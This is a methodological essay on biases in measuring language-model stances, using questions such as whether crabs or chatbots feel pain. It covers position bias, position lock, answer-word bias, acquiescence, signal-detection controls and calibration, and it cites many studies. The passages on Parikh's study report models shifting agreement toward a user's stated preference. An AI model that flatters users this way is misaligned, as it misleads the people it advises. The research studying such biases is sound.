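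A handful of samples gives only a rough estimate of d. With five answers in each order, as in Autenrieth's study of teaching preferences, its standard error can reach 0.32. Averaging d over many pairs gives a better estimate of a model's general lean. If token probabilities are available, two calls per pair are enough, since the researcher can read p₁ and p₂ directly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) do this for comparisons of political texts, such as which of two campaign advertisements is more negative, and average the probabilities over the two orders.

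The direction of the bias differs between models, so a correction estimated on one can't simply be applied to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders and counted the pairs where the verdict changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them and the one shown first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second summary, in 273 of 329 pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker lean (68 second, 38 first). Xu and colleagues tested models that grade a text by choosing from a list of scores. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first item on the list too often and Gemma 3 27B the last, regardless of which score was in that position.

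### What averaging does to the strength of a stance

Averaging over both orders is the standard remedy, and it gets the direction of a preference right. It understates the strength. To see why, it helps to use log-odds (also called logits), ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. Let s be the model's preference for the crab on this scale and β its pull toward the first option. If they add up,

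p₁ = σ(s + β)  and  p₂ = σ(s − β)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns log-odds back into a probability. For a preference of 1 and a pull of 2, p₁ is σ(3), or 0.95, and p₂ is σ(−1), or 0.27. These are the figures for the usual flip pair in the table. Their mean is 0.61. Without any pull, the model would choose the crab with probability σ(1), or 0.73.

The loss occurs because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the first order, position bias can raise the crab's share only from 0.73 to 0.95, but in the second it lowers the share from 0.73 to 0.27. Averaging the two orders preserves the direction of the preference because the curve is symmetrical. The mean exceeds 0.5 when σ(β + s) is larger than σ(β − s), which is true exactly when s is positive.

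Liu and colleagues worked out how much strength is lost. Let D be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good options minus the probability of choosing the second. For pairs close to a tie, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². A pull of 2 means that the model picks the first of two equal options 88% of the time, so D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42. Pairs that are further apart lose a smaller fraction, as these values for a pull of 2 show:

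| True preference (log-odds) | Share without bias | Share after averaging | Apparent preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.74 |

A scale fitted to averaged choices would therefore shrink the distance between close entities, such as the chatbot and the stone, more than the distance between the dog and the stone. It would still rank all of them correctly.

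To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position effect on one set of prompts and measured the judge's sensitivity to quality on another, with and without adjusting for position. Across 15 judges, the predicted and observed losses in sensitivity matched closely (their logarithms correlated at 0.99). With plain averaging over both orders, Llama-4-Scout showed only 54% of the sensitivity that it had after the adjustment for position, and gemma-3n-E4B showed 71%.

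Averaging over the two orders can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models have the same preference for the crab over the chatbot, but one also has a strong bias toward whichever option comes first. After averaging, the biased model seems less sure that crabs feel more pain than chatbots, although the two models differ only in how they respond to the order of the options.

If token probabilities are available, the researcher can average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the example, the average of 3 and −1 is the true preference, 1. This assumes that preference and pull are additive in log-odds. The method also fails when all sampled answers agree, because a share of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. A statistical model with a term for position works better in that case.

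### Strict pairing and random order

A researcher can pick the order at random for each call instead of asking every question equally often in both orders. Over many calls, this gives the same mean, but in a small sample one order will usually come up more often. Ten calls split evenly only about a quarter of the time, and the crab comes first in three or fewer about one time in six. If it comes first in exactly three, its expected share in the example falls to 0.47, and the model appears to prefer the chatbot.

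The cost of random order can be expressed as a variance. For n independent calls, the variance of the estimated mean is

m(1 − m) / n with random order, and

[m(1 − m) − d²/4] / n with strict pairing.

Strict pairing removes the part of the sampling variance that comes from presentation order. With an average choice rate m of 0.61 and a difference d of 0.68 between the two orders, random order needs about twice as many calls for the same precision. If d is near zero, the two methods perform equally well. A researcher who has already used random order can recover most of the lost precision by averaging the answers for each order separately and taking the midpoint of the two averages, but only if the data include the order of each call.

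Across a large set of questions, random order does nearly as well as balanced order. Xu and colleagues had six models grade each text ten times, with the list of scores in balanced orders, random orders or one fixed order. They used two sets of texts that people had also graded. The correlation with the human grades was statistically indistinguishable between balanced and random orders in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and text set, while balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8. About two-thirds of the improvement came with the first three orders. These averages cover hundreds of texts, so chance imbalances largely cancel. A study that depends on a few particular pairs, such as the crab and the chatbot, can't rely on this.

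Asking about a pair repeatedly in the same order is a poor use of calls, because more samples don't reduce position bias. Didenko and colleagues report that Wang et al. (a different group from the one that wrote *My Answer is C*) compared repetition with using both orders, keeping the number of calls the same. GPT-4 judged answers either six times in one order or three times in each of two orders. Agreement with human verdicts was 60.9% with repetition and 62.5% with both orders. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. The gains are modest but require no extra calls.

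### When the answer is "A" both times

A model that answers "A" whether the crab or the chatbot is listed first has a mean of 0.5 across the two orders, the same as a model that chooses at random. The difference d between the orders is 1 for the model that always answers "A" and 0 for the random one, but studies that fit scales to averaged choices often discard it.

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues defend reading a model's answer of "A" in both orders as indifference. They argue that a model with no preference, forced to reply "A" or "B", may default to one letter. In their main example, GPT-4o chose between receiving a car and a sum of money. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so it chose whichever option came first. In a small sample of pairs without a clear winner,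 GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Across many models, scales fitted to choices averaged over both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than scales fitted without averaging.

The car example shows that GPT-4o was reading the options, at least in this comparison. The improvement in fit is weaker evidence than Mazeika and colleagues suggest. Without averaging, the fit counts a preference for a letter as a preference for the option beside it, so averaging should improve the fit whether the preference for the letter expresses indifference between the options or is simply a bias.

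Under the additive formula, the model could also give a fixed letter because a constant pull toward that letter is stronger than its preference. In the example with a preference of 1 and a pull of 2, the model picks the first option 95% of the time when that is the crab and 73% of the time when it is the chatbot. It usually answers "A" in both orders, although without the pull it would choose the crab nearly three times in four. If this explanation is right, $3,000 may be anywhere in the range of sums where the pull outweighs a real preference for the car or the money.

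Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, try to separate superficial tie-breaking from real distortions of judgment by classifying pairwise preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent. They report that order can lead models to choose strictly inferior options. Indifference therefore cannot explain every order effect.

### Position lock

When a model gives the same letter in both orders, this can also mean that the measurement has failed. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call this position lock, where the answer carries no information about the options. They compare the model to a student who always marks the first option without reading the question. If an examiner reverses the options on half the exam papers, the student will have chosen each answer exactly half the time, and the examiner may mistake this for balanced judgment.

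They gave nine models from five companies 18 dilemmas in Korean that have no rule-governed answer, such as consistency versus mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order. Their measure of commitment, extremity, is the average of |2m − 1| over the dilemmas, which is the consistency measure of Nutter and colleagues on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor would probably take a low score to mean that a model has no firm values.

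Six of the models had extremity scores between 0.77 and 0.95. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5 (0.48), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.34) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.06), also had the most locked dilemmas, in which the model's majority answer was the same letter in both orders. Of the 18 dilemmas, 9 were locked for Sonnet, 11 for Opus and all 18 for DeepSeek, compared with at most 4 for any other model. The correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986.

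Won and colleagues warn against treating this correlation as a discovery. The correlation follows largely from the inequality above, because a pair with a large d has a mean near 0.5 and adds little to extremity. The dilemmas where the letter changed with the content are more informative. On those, extremity was 0.62 for Opus and 0.87 for Sonnet, so neither model was indifferent when its answers depended on the options.

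Some apparent lock is due to chance. If a model picks "A" or "B" at random with equal probability, the probability that "A" has the majority of 20 answers is 0.412, and likewise for "B". The probability that the same letter has the majority in both orders is then 2 × 0.412², or about 0.34, so about 6 of 18 dilemmas would be expected to appear locked by chance. DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above this level, but Sonnet's nine could be due to chance.

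Repeating the questions under different conditions gave stronger evidence. Won and colleagues first questioned Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. They then sent the same questions directly to the models through the developer interface (the API), and finally repeated them with reasoning switched on.

| | Original program | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning on |
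|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8: extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8: share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5: extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5: share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned no answer through the API without an allowance for reasoning. A low score is not good evidence of indifference if it rises this much when only the means of access changes. Reasoning explains only part of the change. For Opus and Sonnet, extremity rose when the program changed, though reasoning was off both before and after. Even in the last condition, Opus reasoned before only 17.6% of its answers. Won and colleagues claim only that the earlier figures measured position, not that the later ones are the models' true values.

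Opus declined to choose 10.3% of the time through the API, sometimes because it said a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. It never declined through the command-line program, and it also stopped declining through the API when Won and colleagues added typical instructions for an AI agent to the requests. So a model may sometimes give a fixed letter in place of "it depends" when the instructions don't allow that answer, which is fairly close to what Mazeika and colleagues propose. The program that reads the answers can also produce a fixed letter by itself. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 answers, and the original software had extracted an "A" or a "B" from the text of the refusals.

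A model's lock rate on one task doesn't reliably predict its lock rate on another. Haiku 4.5, which so often chose the second summary in *BayesJudge*, was locked on only one of the 18 dilemmas, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was nearly neutral between summaries, was locked on all of them. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, also gave the same majority letter in both orders on 3 dilemmas in Korean, but on at most one in English.

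Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items beside every measure of extremity and comparing that share with the level expected by chance. A low extremity score has no clear meaning until that comparison rules out position lock. The advice applies beyond dilemmas. In a before-and-after comparison like that of Nutter and colleagues, with choices averaged over both orders, a model that became more position-locked would appear less decided even if its preferences had not changed.

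### Testing a particular pair

If a model answers "A" in both orders for the crab and the chatbot, either reading may be right, so the researcher has to test that pair. A sensible start is a control question in the same format with a much clearer answer, such as a dog against a stone. If the model still answers "A" in both orders, the format has failed and the result for the crab and the chatbot is uninformative. If it chooses the dog in both orders, it can follow the content, and its repeated "A" for the crab and the chatbot probably reflects something about that closer pair.

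The next step is to change one side gradually. In the choice between the car and money, the researcher would raise the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps, in both orders, and note where the model switches from the car to the money. A model that is exactly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. Suppose the switch comes at $2,000 when the money is option A and at $6,000 when the car is (invented figures). The model then chooses option A in both orders at every sum in between, and it would be misleading to call it indifferent over that whole range. For pain, the researcher could compare the chatbot with a series of entities, from a dog through a crab and an ant to a sponge. If the model chooses the same letter in both orders for one entity, that is compatible with a tie. If it does so for every entity from the dog to the sponge, either its bias toward that letter is very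 strong or it has no settled way of comparing animals with chatbots. Having no settled way of comparing them differs from indifference, because a model that considers two things equal can still rank them both against a third.

Token probabilities can reveal a preference even when a model almost always answers with the same letter. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0.99 when the crab is option A and 0.90 when the chatbot is. Nearly every sampled answer would be "A", and the crab's share, averaged over the two orders, would be 0.55. But the log-odds for the crab are 4.6 in the first order and −2.2 in the second, and their average of 1.2 corresponds to a share of 0.77. If the probability of "A" were the same in both orders, the average log-odds would be zero, as one would expect if the model were indifferent or ignored the options.

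To separate those two cases, the researcher can ask again under conditions that make the content easier to engage with, for example with reasoning switched on or with an explicit option to call the two equal. If the model then chooses the crab in both orders, its fixed choice of letter was a failure of the original probe. If it reasons about both entities and finds no basis for preferring either, or selects the tie, indifference is the better description. If the result still changes between conditions, it is more accurate to report the pair as unresolved, with p₁ and p₂ given separately, than to enter it in the scale as 0.5.

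## Yes/no questions and the pull toward one answer word

A yes/no question concerns one entity at a time, so unlike a forced choice, it can show whether a model attributes pain to an entity at all. A model that is asked "Can a crab feel pain?", and then the same question about a dog, a chatbot and a stone, can answer yes for two of them, all four or none. Yes/no questions also require fewer calls for long lists. A hundred entities take 100 questions, or 200 if each has a positive and a negative version, while forced choices between every pair take 4,950.

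The model sets its own threshold for answering "yes". A model that rates crab pain as fairly likely may still answer "no" because it treats "can feel pain" as a claim that needs firm evidence. The answer may also come from a general tendency to favor one answer word, regardless of the question. Either would change the share of "yes" answers, so that share alone doesn't show the model's stance on crab pain.

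### Agreement, answer words and caution

Acquiescence, answer-word bias and a cautious threshold can all produce the same answer to a single question. The table shows how a respondent with no opinion about crabs would answer if it had only one of these tendencies.

| Tendency | "Can a crab feel pain?" | "Is a crab unable to feel pain?" | "Do you disagree that a crab can feel pain?" |
|---|---|---|---|
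| Goes along with the statement about crabs | yes | yes | no |
| Prefers the word "yes" | yes | yes | yes |
| Prefers the word "no" | no | no | no |
| Affirms pain only on strong evidence | no | yes | yes |
| Affirms anything only on strong evidence | no | no | no |

Asking only "Can a crab feel pain?" divides the rows into just two groups. Adding "Is a crab unable to feel pain?" identifies the respondent who is cautious about pain in particular, because that respondent's answers are consistent with each other. This caution is arguably part of the stance, since a model that denies crab pain under either wording really does deny it, even if it requires strong evidence. The "disagree" question then separates acquiescence from a preference for the word "yes".

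The two rows with three "no" answers remain identical. As long as "no" is the only way to decline, a preference for that word produces the same answers as a reluctance to affirm anything. Huang points out that an answer's printed position also coincides with the word and the verdict, so separating the three requires a design that varies each independently.

### Questions with known answers

Braun tested five models for acquiescence: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. The 7,595 questions came from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five phrasings. For a contract clause, the neutral phrasing was "What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the permitted answers. The other four were to be answered "yes" or "no": "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't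 you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun also reports more "no" answers to the "disagree" question in four of the five models, although "no" there means accepting the statement. These two results are the basis for the conclusion that the models favour "no" regardless of its meaning. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

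The evidence from the "disagree" question is weaker than it looks. Braun compares its "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral form. But a model that answers "no" to this question is accepting the first option, so the baseline should be the number of times it chose the first option. The table shows how often each model accepted the statement in the English tasks, calculated from Braun's counts.

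| Model | Neutral: chose the first option | "Do you agree?": "yes" | "Do you disagree?": "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

A consistent model would have the same figure in all three columns. In every model, the "agree" and "disagree" figures are both below the neutral one. A pull toward "no" doesn't explain this, because it would lower the "agree" figure and raise the "disagree" figure. Treating "agree" and "disagree" as a flip pair gives a pull toward "yes" in four models, with b between 0.20 and 0.30, and almost none in GPT-4o (−0.02). The prompts list "Yes" before "No", so the pull toward "yes" could also be a pull toward the first option.

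The neutral question, which served as the baseline, has a bias of its own. One English task was to decide whether a clause sets a cap on liability, and about half of the clauses did. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between "Cap" and "Uncapped", it answered "Cap" for all but five of more than 1,200 clauses and was right half the time. With the plain yes/no question, it was right 80% of the time. Most of the additional "no" answers that the yes/no question produced on this task were therefore corrections.

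Braun's counts do show something like acquiescence if one compares the yes/no forms with each other. In all five models, "yes" was 1 to 8 percentage points more common after "Do you agree that" than after the plain question, and 5 to 16 points more common after "Don't you agree that". The second difference is hard to interpret because "yes" to a negative question can mean either agreement or disagreement. Braun makes this criticism of Tjuatja et al. (2024), the first study to look specifically for acquiescence in language models. That study added phrases like "wouldn't you say" to 176 survey questions, such as whether people see themselves as sharers or receivers of news, and found no consistent pattern in models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation.

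An answer key removes the need for a separate neutral baseline. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, used 6,600 yes/no questions on arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge. "Yes" was correct for half of them, so an unbiased model should say "yes" about half the time. All 12 of the open models they tested, from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, leaned moderately toward "no". Larger models and those with instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) were usually more balanced. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers 91% of the time before instruction tuning and 63% afterwards. A model could also lean toward "no" without preferring the word, if it says "yes" only when its confidence is high.

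### Moral and personal decisions

Most questions about contested entities have no answer key, which makes them more like moral dilemmas than arithmetic. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people in three studies and traced the source of the biases in a fourth. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good.

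In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This omission bias is easy to confuse with a pull toward "no", because answering "no" to "Do you report it?" also means doing nothing. But it can also favour "yes" when "yes" means not changing anything, as in "Do you stay?", asked about a job that the respondent hates but that helps many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

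To separate the two biases, the second study (474 participants) used logically equivalent versions of the same dilemmas, and the third (491 participants) used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. If a roommate needs help during an important call, for example, a respondent who answers "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on it has given contradictory advice. In the Reddit dilemmas, according to 404 Media, answers differed between the two wordings by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o did not show the tendency toward "no" in the second study, and the published abstract attributes the tendency to "most" models.

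The fourth study suggests that the bias comes from training models to be chatbots. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without this training had neither, nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This seems to conflict with Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that instruction tuning made answers more balanced, but the two kinds of question are different. Training can help a model find the right answer to a reading question, which leaves less room for bias. A dilemma has no right answer, and the same training may have taught the model to withhold its endorsement.

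*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) covers far more models, 106 in all, released over about four years. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No" to questions about 20 everyday choices, such as what to call a cat. Parikh asked about each of the two options in a separate conversation. On average, models said "yes" 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question also named the alternative, Willow, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?"

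A rate of 31% means that models often rejected both names. This could happen without a pull toward "no", because neither name is better when the two are equally good. The 71% rate could likewise occur without a pull toward "yes", since both names may be good enough. The rate varied even more between models than between wordings. Claude Opus 4.8 said "yes" to "Is Luna the better choice?" and its equivalents 1% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, GPT-6 Astra 61% and Claude Sonnet 5 84%.

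Parikh mainly studies how models respond when the user signals which answer they want. With "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models mostly agreed more often than with the neutral question, and newer ones less often. Agreement rose by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, and fell by 42 in Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose above the neutral question in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A single score for acquiescence would be misleading, because many of these models agree less often when the user expresses a preference one way and more often when the user expresses it another way.

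Parikh also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, with each letter meaning "yes" half the time. Much of the extra agreement in older models then disappeared. The effect of "right?" fell from 32 points to 4 in MythoMax and from 24 to 6 in Phi-4, so most of the apparent acquiescence was a preference for the word "yes". The resistance, however, persisted with letters in 48 of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less after "right?".

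### Why the direction varies

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from their baselines. Braun's baseline is a question that some models answered lopsidedly. Parikh found that "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points on average relative to "Should I go with Luna?", but by only 1 point relative to the question that named both options. This was largely because models said "yes" to the first neutral question so much more often. The same models can appear to resist the user or to be almost unaffected by the tag, depending on which neutral question is the baseline.

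A "no" can also be ambiguous, because a model that has to reply in one word may use it to deny, to refuse or to say "it depends". In Parikh's study, a person read 47 of the longer replies that opened with "no" and classed 24 of them as refusals or "it depends", so Parikh draws conclusions only from the rate of agreement. When the question is whether a chatbot feels pain, a model may well avoid committing itself, so a high share of "no" answers could include many that are not denials.

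A high cut-off for "yes" would have an effect similar to a pull toward "no". Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had models simulate human judgments of value statements and of the sentiment of texts, and found more negative judgments in a binary format than on a continuous scale. One explanation is that the models' cut-off is above the middle of the scale. For example, a model that would rate crab pain at 55 out of 100 may answer "no" to "Can a crab feel pain?" because its cut-off is above 55.

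The pull toward one answer word differs between models because of their training. As with position bias, researchers therefore have to measure it in the model they are studying, with the same question wording as in the study and preferably on the same subject.

### The polarity flip and where it fails

The simplest way to measure the pull toward one answer word is the polarity flip, which asks both "Can a crab feel pain?" and "Is a crab unable to feel pain?" If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of pain-affirming answers to the first and second question, the stance is z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and the pull toward "yes" is b = p₊ − p₋. For the invented model from the beginning, the positive question alone gives a pain-affirming share of 80%, while the two questions together give 70%.

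The calculation requires the two questions to be exact opposites, and it's not clear that they are. Huang calls his own pair, "approve" and "oppose", "intended complements", but a person can do neither. "Unable to feel pain" looks like a stricter opposite, but it can suggest an impairment, as if the question were about a crab under anaesthetic. For a stone, it may suggest that stones are the kind of thing that could have had the ability. "Feel pain" may also change meaning between the two questions. A model could answer "yes" to the first because crabs react to injury and "yes" to the second because crabs may not suffer as people do. Its b would then be positive without any bias toward the word "yes".

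Uncertainty causes a more serious error. Suppose a model agrees that an animal can feel pain only if it puts the probability above 70%, and agrees that the animal cannot feel pain only if it puts that probability below 30%. If it puts the probability for crabs at 50%, it answers "no" to both questions every time. Then p₊ is 0, p₋ is 1, z is 0 and b is −1. The model gets the highest possible score for a pull toward "no", even though its answers are reasonable and never vary. More samples would not correct this, because the model can express doubt only by answering "no".

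A stricter opposite is "Is it false that a crab can feel pain?", but it is harder to read, and a model that misreads the negation answers the wrong question. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2025) compared 23 models' answers to positive and negative framings of ethical decisions, and they describe sensitivity to negation as systematic. Braun's detailed counts for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. A model that understands "Do you disagree that…?" should answer "yes" more often when the statement is false. Llama did so on one of the two largest English tasks, but on the other it answered "yes" more often when the statement was true. The difference was at least 18 percentage points on both tasks.

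Misreading leaves a recognisable pattern. Let q be the probability that a model affirms pain when it reads the question correctly, and r the share of negative questions that it reads as positive. If it has no preference for either word, then

p₊ = q  and  p₋ = q − r(2q − 1)

so that

z = (1 − r)(2q − 1)  and  b = r(2q − 1).

Suppose the model misses one negation in four. For a dog, with q at 0.9, z is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and b is 0.2. For a stone, with q at 0.1, z is −0.6 instead of −0.8, and b is −0.2. The model appears to prefer "yes" for dogs and "no" for stones, whereas a real preference for "yes" would generally make b positive for both. Researchers who tested only animals likely to get a "yes" could easily take missed negations for a yes-bias, so it is worth also running the flip on some entities likely to get a "no".

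A researcher can sometimes avoid negation by using an antonym. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues reword yes/no questions in four ways, using antonyms, synonyms and two strengths of agreement-seeking phrase. But "can feel pain" has no everyday antonym. "Insensitive to pain" still contains a negative prefix, and it can also describe someone who feels pain but bears it well.

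### Control items

Researchers can check how a model uses "yes" and "no" by asking about entities whose status is hardly disputed, before they interpret its answers about disputed cases such as crabs. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, turns the answers to these control questions into two numbers. One measures how well the model distinguishes clear positives from clear negatives, and the other measures how readily it says "yes".

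Let H (for "hits") be the share of "yes" on clear positives, such as "Can a dog feel pain?", and F (for "false alarms") the share on clear negatives, such as "Can a stone feel pain?" Then the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)  and  c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)].

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ in the Thurstone model, so Φ⁻¹(H) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share H of the area to its left. Textbooks usually write z(H), but z already stands for the stance here. The theory assumes that each question produces evidence for "yes", which varies between conversations along a bell curve, and that the respondent says "yes" when the evidence passes a cut-off. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence for positives and for negatives. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. If c is negative,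 the respondent is biased toward "yes", and if it is positive, toward "no".

Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of the clear positives and 60% of the clear negatives. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77. The model can partly tell the two groups apart, but it is strongly biased toward "yes". With the same sensitivity and a cut-off at the midpoint, it would say "yes" to about 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives.

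Suppose this model says "yes" to 70% of questions about crabs. That is a weaker attribution of pain than it appears on its own, because the model would say "yes" 78% of the time about an entity exactly halfway between the controls (Φ(0.77) is about 0.78). The crab's position, Φ⁻¹(0.7) or 0.52, is only about a quarter of the way from the negatives at 0.25 to the positives at 1.28. The answers about crabs cannot show this by themselves, because counting hits and false alarms requires questions with known correct answers.

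Braun's legal questions have an answer key, so the same arithmetic works on the published counts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the two largest English tasks:

| Task and question | "Yes" when true (H) | "Yes" when false (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap, plain yes/no | 66% | 7% | 1.92 | 0.53 |
| Liability cap, "Do you agree" | 88% | 15% | 2.20 | −0.08 |
| Definition, plain yes/no | 98% | 86% | 0.91 | −1.54 |
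| Definition, "Do you agree" | 99.6% | 93% | 1.13 | −2.06 |

One model leaned toward "no" when asked whether a clause caps liability and strongly toward "yes" when asked whether a sentence defines a term. Adding "Do you agree" moved the criterion toward "yes" by more than half a unit in both tasks and changed the sensitivity much less. Control items about contract law would therefore give a poor estimate of the bias in questions about pain, and control items worded differently from those questions would not be much better. Bhatt and Ivanova likewise found that a correction estimated with one prompt format seldom worked with another.

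Asking the control questions in both positive and negative versions helps to identify the source of a response bias. In the negative version, the correct answer to "Is a stone unable to feel pain?" is clearly "yes", and for a dog it is clearly "no". A model that is biased toward the word "yes" will have a criterion below zero in both versions. A model that attributes pain too generously will have a criterion below zero for "can feel pain" but above zero for "unable to feel pain". A model that processes negations incorrectly will have lower sensitivity in the negative version.

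The items are hard to choose. A current model will probably say "yes" to every dog and "no" to every stone, making H 1 and F 0. Neither formula can then be computed, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at those values. A common correction adds half a "yes" and half a "no" to each group, but this only makes the formulas computable. If every control is this easy, the cut-off could be almost anywhere between dogs and stones without changing any answers. Harder controls would locate it more precisely, but there is less agreement about the correct answer for animals closer to the crab.

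Factual questions about the contested entity partly address this problem. Bhatt and Ivanova's general-knowledge items include pairs such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. In the same style, a researcher could ask "Can a crab shed its shell?" and "Can a crab spin a web?", which keep the entity and most of the wording of the pain question. If the model answers these accurately, without favoring yes or no, and still denies that crabs feel pain whether the question is worded positively or negatively, a preference for one answer word is an unlikely explanation. The model may still apply a stricter standard to claims about feelings than to claims about shells. This seems quite likely for the chatbot, since developers may have trained the model to answer questions about machine feelings in a particular way. Asking more questions about what else a chatbot can do would not detect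 that.

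## Statistical corrections for response bias

Asking every question in both orders, or with both polarities, doubles the number of calls to the model. To make fewer calls, researchers can ask most questions once, estimate the model's bias from a few extra questions, and subtract that estimate from all the answers. They call this calibration, by analogy with zeroing a scale before use.

### Dividing by the answer to an empty question

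Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known of these corrections in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label another. When they replaced the new review with "N/A", which supports neither label, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% with one set of examples. They treated this as the bias of that prompt and corrected for it by dividing each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A".

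The same arithmetic works for a yes/no question. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for the crab and 0.7 when "N/A" replaces the crab. Dividing gives 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for "yes" and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for "no". Rescaling these to sum to one gives "yes" a probability of 0.63. In log-odds, the correction is the subtraction 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. This is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7, so the crab's 0.8 still counts as a "yes".

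Subtraction can only fix a bias that shifts all answers by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues found that the bias usually took this form. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified far too many reviews as positive, but raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. Across their tasks, the correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The choice of empty input affected the result. On one test of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three inputs, "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

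The weak point of this correction is its assumption that "N/A" has no content. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that the assumption fails on a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both texts, the model favored judging that the sentence answers the question, probably because the two texts match. Subtracting this preference created a new bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the texts under study and averages over several draws, but Zhou and colleagues report that this failed on the same task.

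Questions about pain are likely to have this problem too. A model may answer "no" to "Can N/A feel pain?" because "N/A" doesn't name anything that could feel. If the probability of "yes" to that question is 0.1, the correction raises the probability of "yes" from 0.4 to 0.86 for a crab and from 0.1 to 0.5 for a stone. The model's answer for crabs then changes from "no" to "yes", and its answer for stones changes from "no" to an even split.

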